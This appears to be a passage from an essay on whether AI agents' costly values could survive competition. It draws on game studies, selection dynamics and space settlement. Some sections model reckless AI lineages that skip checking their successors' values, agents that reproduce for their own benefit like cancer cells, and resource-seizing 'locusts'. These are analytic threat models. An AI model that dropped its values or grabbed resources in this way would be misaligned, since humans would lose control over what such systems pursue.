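Sharks and gorillas both survive because no animal is best both on land and in water, but a sufficiently general AI agent might be best at everything. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* compares AI to computing, where general-purpose machines replaced special-purpose ones from 1945 onwards. Specialisation later returned within computing, and much of today's AI runs on graphics chips, which do certain calculations far more efficiently than general-purpose processors.

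*What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, suggests that energy costs would favour many specialised agents over one large one. But a specialist is worth developing only if it does enough jobs to recover its development cost. Suppose a general agent does a job for 20 cents, and a specialist does it equally well for 5 cents but costs $3 million to develop. The specialist pays for itself after 20 million jobs, or after 100 million if the general agent's cost falls to 8 cents. If the general agent still costs 20 cents but AI reduces the cost of developing the specialist to $30,000, 200,000 jobs are enough. Cheaper AI could therefore close small niches or open many more.

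Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on specialists and generalists in *Digital Red Queen*. They used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make one another crash. They evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs defeated or tied with 96% of these opponents, but on average each one did so against only 28%.

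The researchers then ran the process for several rounds, evolving each new program against earlier winners. In 96 independent runs, programs tended to become better at defeating unfamiliar opponents. They also came to perform more alike, although their code did not become more similar. One program defeated about 80% of the human-written ones.

This supports the idea that varied competition favours generalists, but the convergence was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. By their fitted trend, complete convergence would take exponentially many rounds. Core War also rewards programs for surviving against any opponent, whereas a customer who needs a translation does not care whether the translator can also write software.

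Even where specialists survive, they may share a lineage. The owner of a general model could train a small, cheap version for each profitable task, and these versions might all have the same values. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines up to five companies, each running a million copies of its best one to three AIs, which he counts as about ten minds. Millions of agents could then fill thousands of niches with only about ten sets of values among them.

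### Do cycles disappear as skill rises?

The three strains of *E. coli* on the undisturbed plates survived because each beat one rival and lost to the other. AI strategies might form similar cycles, unless very skilled agents all end up playing the same way.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues tested this idea in nine games, including versions of Go and StarCraft II, in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by varying how far ahead a search program looked and adding some players that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into layers. The top layer contained the strategies that an ideal player would mix to avoid being exploited. They removed that layer and repeated the process with the remaining players.

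The layers of strategies were widest at middling skill and narrowed towards the top. Beginners' styles can counter one another in many ways, while the best players win mainly through skill. But even in Go on a tiny board, the top layer contained more than one strategy.

Czarnecki and colleagues looked mainly at games that people enjoy, which need to reward practice. In Colonel Blotto, which game theorists designed for study, the layers kept growing with skill. Each player secretly divides an army among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. With six units and three battlefields, a split of 3–3–0 beats 2–2–2, which beats 4–1–1, which beats 3–3–0. Every split loses to some other, so a better player cannot escape the cycle by finding a perfect one. Whether competition among AI agents would be more like Go or Blotto is an open question. Blotto may be closer where agents must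 divide limited resources without knowing their rivals' plans, as in cyber defence.

Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, show that similarity can suppress cycles too. Suppose x and y are the traits of two competitors, measured from the population's average. If results change smoothly with traits, the advantage of x over y is approximately

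r(x) − r(y) + h(x, y),

where r is a rating and h depends on how the two sets of traits interact. Halving the differences within the population roughly halves the gap in ratings but reduces the interaction to a quarter. Once competitors are similar enough, the ratings nearly always decide the winner, which leaves a hierarchy without cycles.

Selection can create such a hierarchy because it often makes competitors more similar. But if the population settles where a small change in any trait no longer improves the rating, differences in rating shrink as fast as the interaction does. Cycles can then persist, provided competitors differ in at least two traits. Cebra and Strang also cite agents that defeat superhuman Go programs but lose to amateurs, so even a highly skilled player can have a weakness.

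In Core War, Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer cycles when they evolved programs against up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest one. The wider range of opponents caused this reduction, so it does not show that skill alone removes cycles.

Cycles would help costly values less than they help diversity, because a cycle protects a value only if that value helps beat some opponent. Suppose two Blotto players use the same strategy, but one has a scruple that slows its growth equally against every opponent. The opponents' strategies affect both types alike, so the scrupulous type declines relative to the other as it would under steady selection. The strategy may keep returning as the cycle turns, but each time a smaller proportion of its users have the scruple. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) describes the same result for two-player zero-sum games,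 where one player's gain is the other's loss. Replicator dynamics eliminates strategies that do worse than another against every opponent, and then circulates among the rest.

### Exact copying and cheap redesign

If an AI lineage grew only by copying its weights exactly, selection could not favour its less scrupulous members because it would have none. This is probably the best reason to think AI values could last longer than biological traits under the same pressure.

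But weights only partly determine an agent's behaviour. Identical copies may receive different instructions, build up different memories and learn from one another. *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, a post on Hanson's blog, argues that human cultures have drifted back towards the attitudes of hunter-gatherers because selection on them has been weak. It adds that human-level AI would not directly solve the problem of cultural drift. Millidge foresees a similar danger inside large groups of cooperating AIs, where some members might start to reproduce for their own benefit, like cancer cells in a body.

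Redesign is a greater threat, because a lineage that avoids it will fall behind those that improve. But each new design could drop a costly value, on purpose or by mistake, and so produce an imitator that can take over a shelter because it lacks that burden.

Carlsmith suggests that agents that do not mind how their successors' values change could skip the work of checking those values. Suppose each redesign makes an agent 10% more productive. Reckless agents complete one every 12 months, while careful agents need 14 because they test the new version's values. After 70 years, reckless agents have completed ten more redesigns and are about 2.6 times as productive. But if there were only 30 improvements to find, reckless agents would run out after 30 years and careful agents would catch up five years later. By then, though, reckless agents might have taken most of the resources.

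A reckless lineage of AI agents may outcompete others without preserving its own values. Selection would favour its habit of not checking whether its successors share those values, but any other value could change greatly.

Having more independent lineages makes it more likely that at least one agent keeps a costly value, but also that a competitor without the value appears. Suppose ten lineages share a value, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing it in a redesign. The chance that all ten still have it after 50 years is less than 1%, compared with about 60% for a single lineage. If all the lineages compete for the same resources, one competitor without the value may be enough to eliminate it everywhere.

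### Distance as a refuge

Agents that settled around different stars might not have to compete for the same resources. Light takes over four years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, so sending a question there and getting an answer would take nearly nine years. By Lo and Zhao's estimate of how long an AI generation lasts, that is 9 to 35 generations. A distant settlement would therefore have to run itself. Millidge concludes that an AI could expand only as far as it trusted its successors to keep its values.

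Whether distance would protect such a settlement depends on how easy it is to attack. Suppose one unit of defence stops D units of attack, and a fraction e of an attacking force survives the journey. If the settlement spends a share d of its resources on defence, an attacker can capture at most the remaining 1 − d, and to win it must launch more than dD/e. An attack therefore costs more than it gains if

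d > e/(e + D).

The table shows the minimum share when half of the attacking force survives the journey.

| Units of attack stopped by one unit of defence | Share needed for defence | Share left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 5% | 95% |

If defence is much easier than attack, a settlement can keep values that divert resources from growth, because it only has to guard what it has and does not have to grow as fast as its rivals. If attack is easier, defence leaves few resources for those values. This assumes that attackers weigh losses against gains, but Carlsmith's locusts enjoy building weapons and might attack even when they expect to lose more than they gain. They would shrink relative to more prudent locusts, though perhaps too late to save the settlement.

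Nobody has evidence on whether defence would have the advantage in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that it would at perhaps 80%, and therefore estimated that unrestricted competition with locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith said he was surprised by how confident people are about this.

A defensive advantage would also favour whoever arrived first. If locusts travel 1% faster, a slower fleet with a one-year head start stays in front for 101 years. With the same 1% gap at close to the speed of light, the slower fleet would need a head start of about 10 million years to be the first to reach everything within a billion light-years. But the speed of light limits how much faster the locusts can go. If the slower fleet travels at 99.99% of that speed and the locusts at 99.999%, a head start of about 90,000 years is enough to cover the same distance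 first. A careful civilisation could keep what it had already settled but might lose most of the unclaimed stars. In the competition–colonization trade-off, by contrast, a fast settler survives by staying ahead of a stronger rival that can always displace it.

The same commenter mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state. An agent that could trigger it might destroy every settlement, however well defended, even if the agent had few resources.

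A distant settlement can still change from within. If its agents redesign themselves and compete for local resources, a version without the costly value can spread there just as it would on Earth. Exact copying would prevent this as long as the settlement did not need to change. This protection would be accidental if the agents copied themselves exactly because doing so took few resources, and deliberate if they gave up useful improvements to keep their values.
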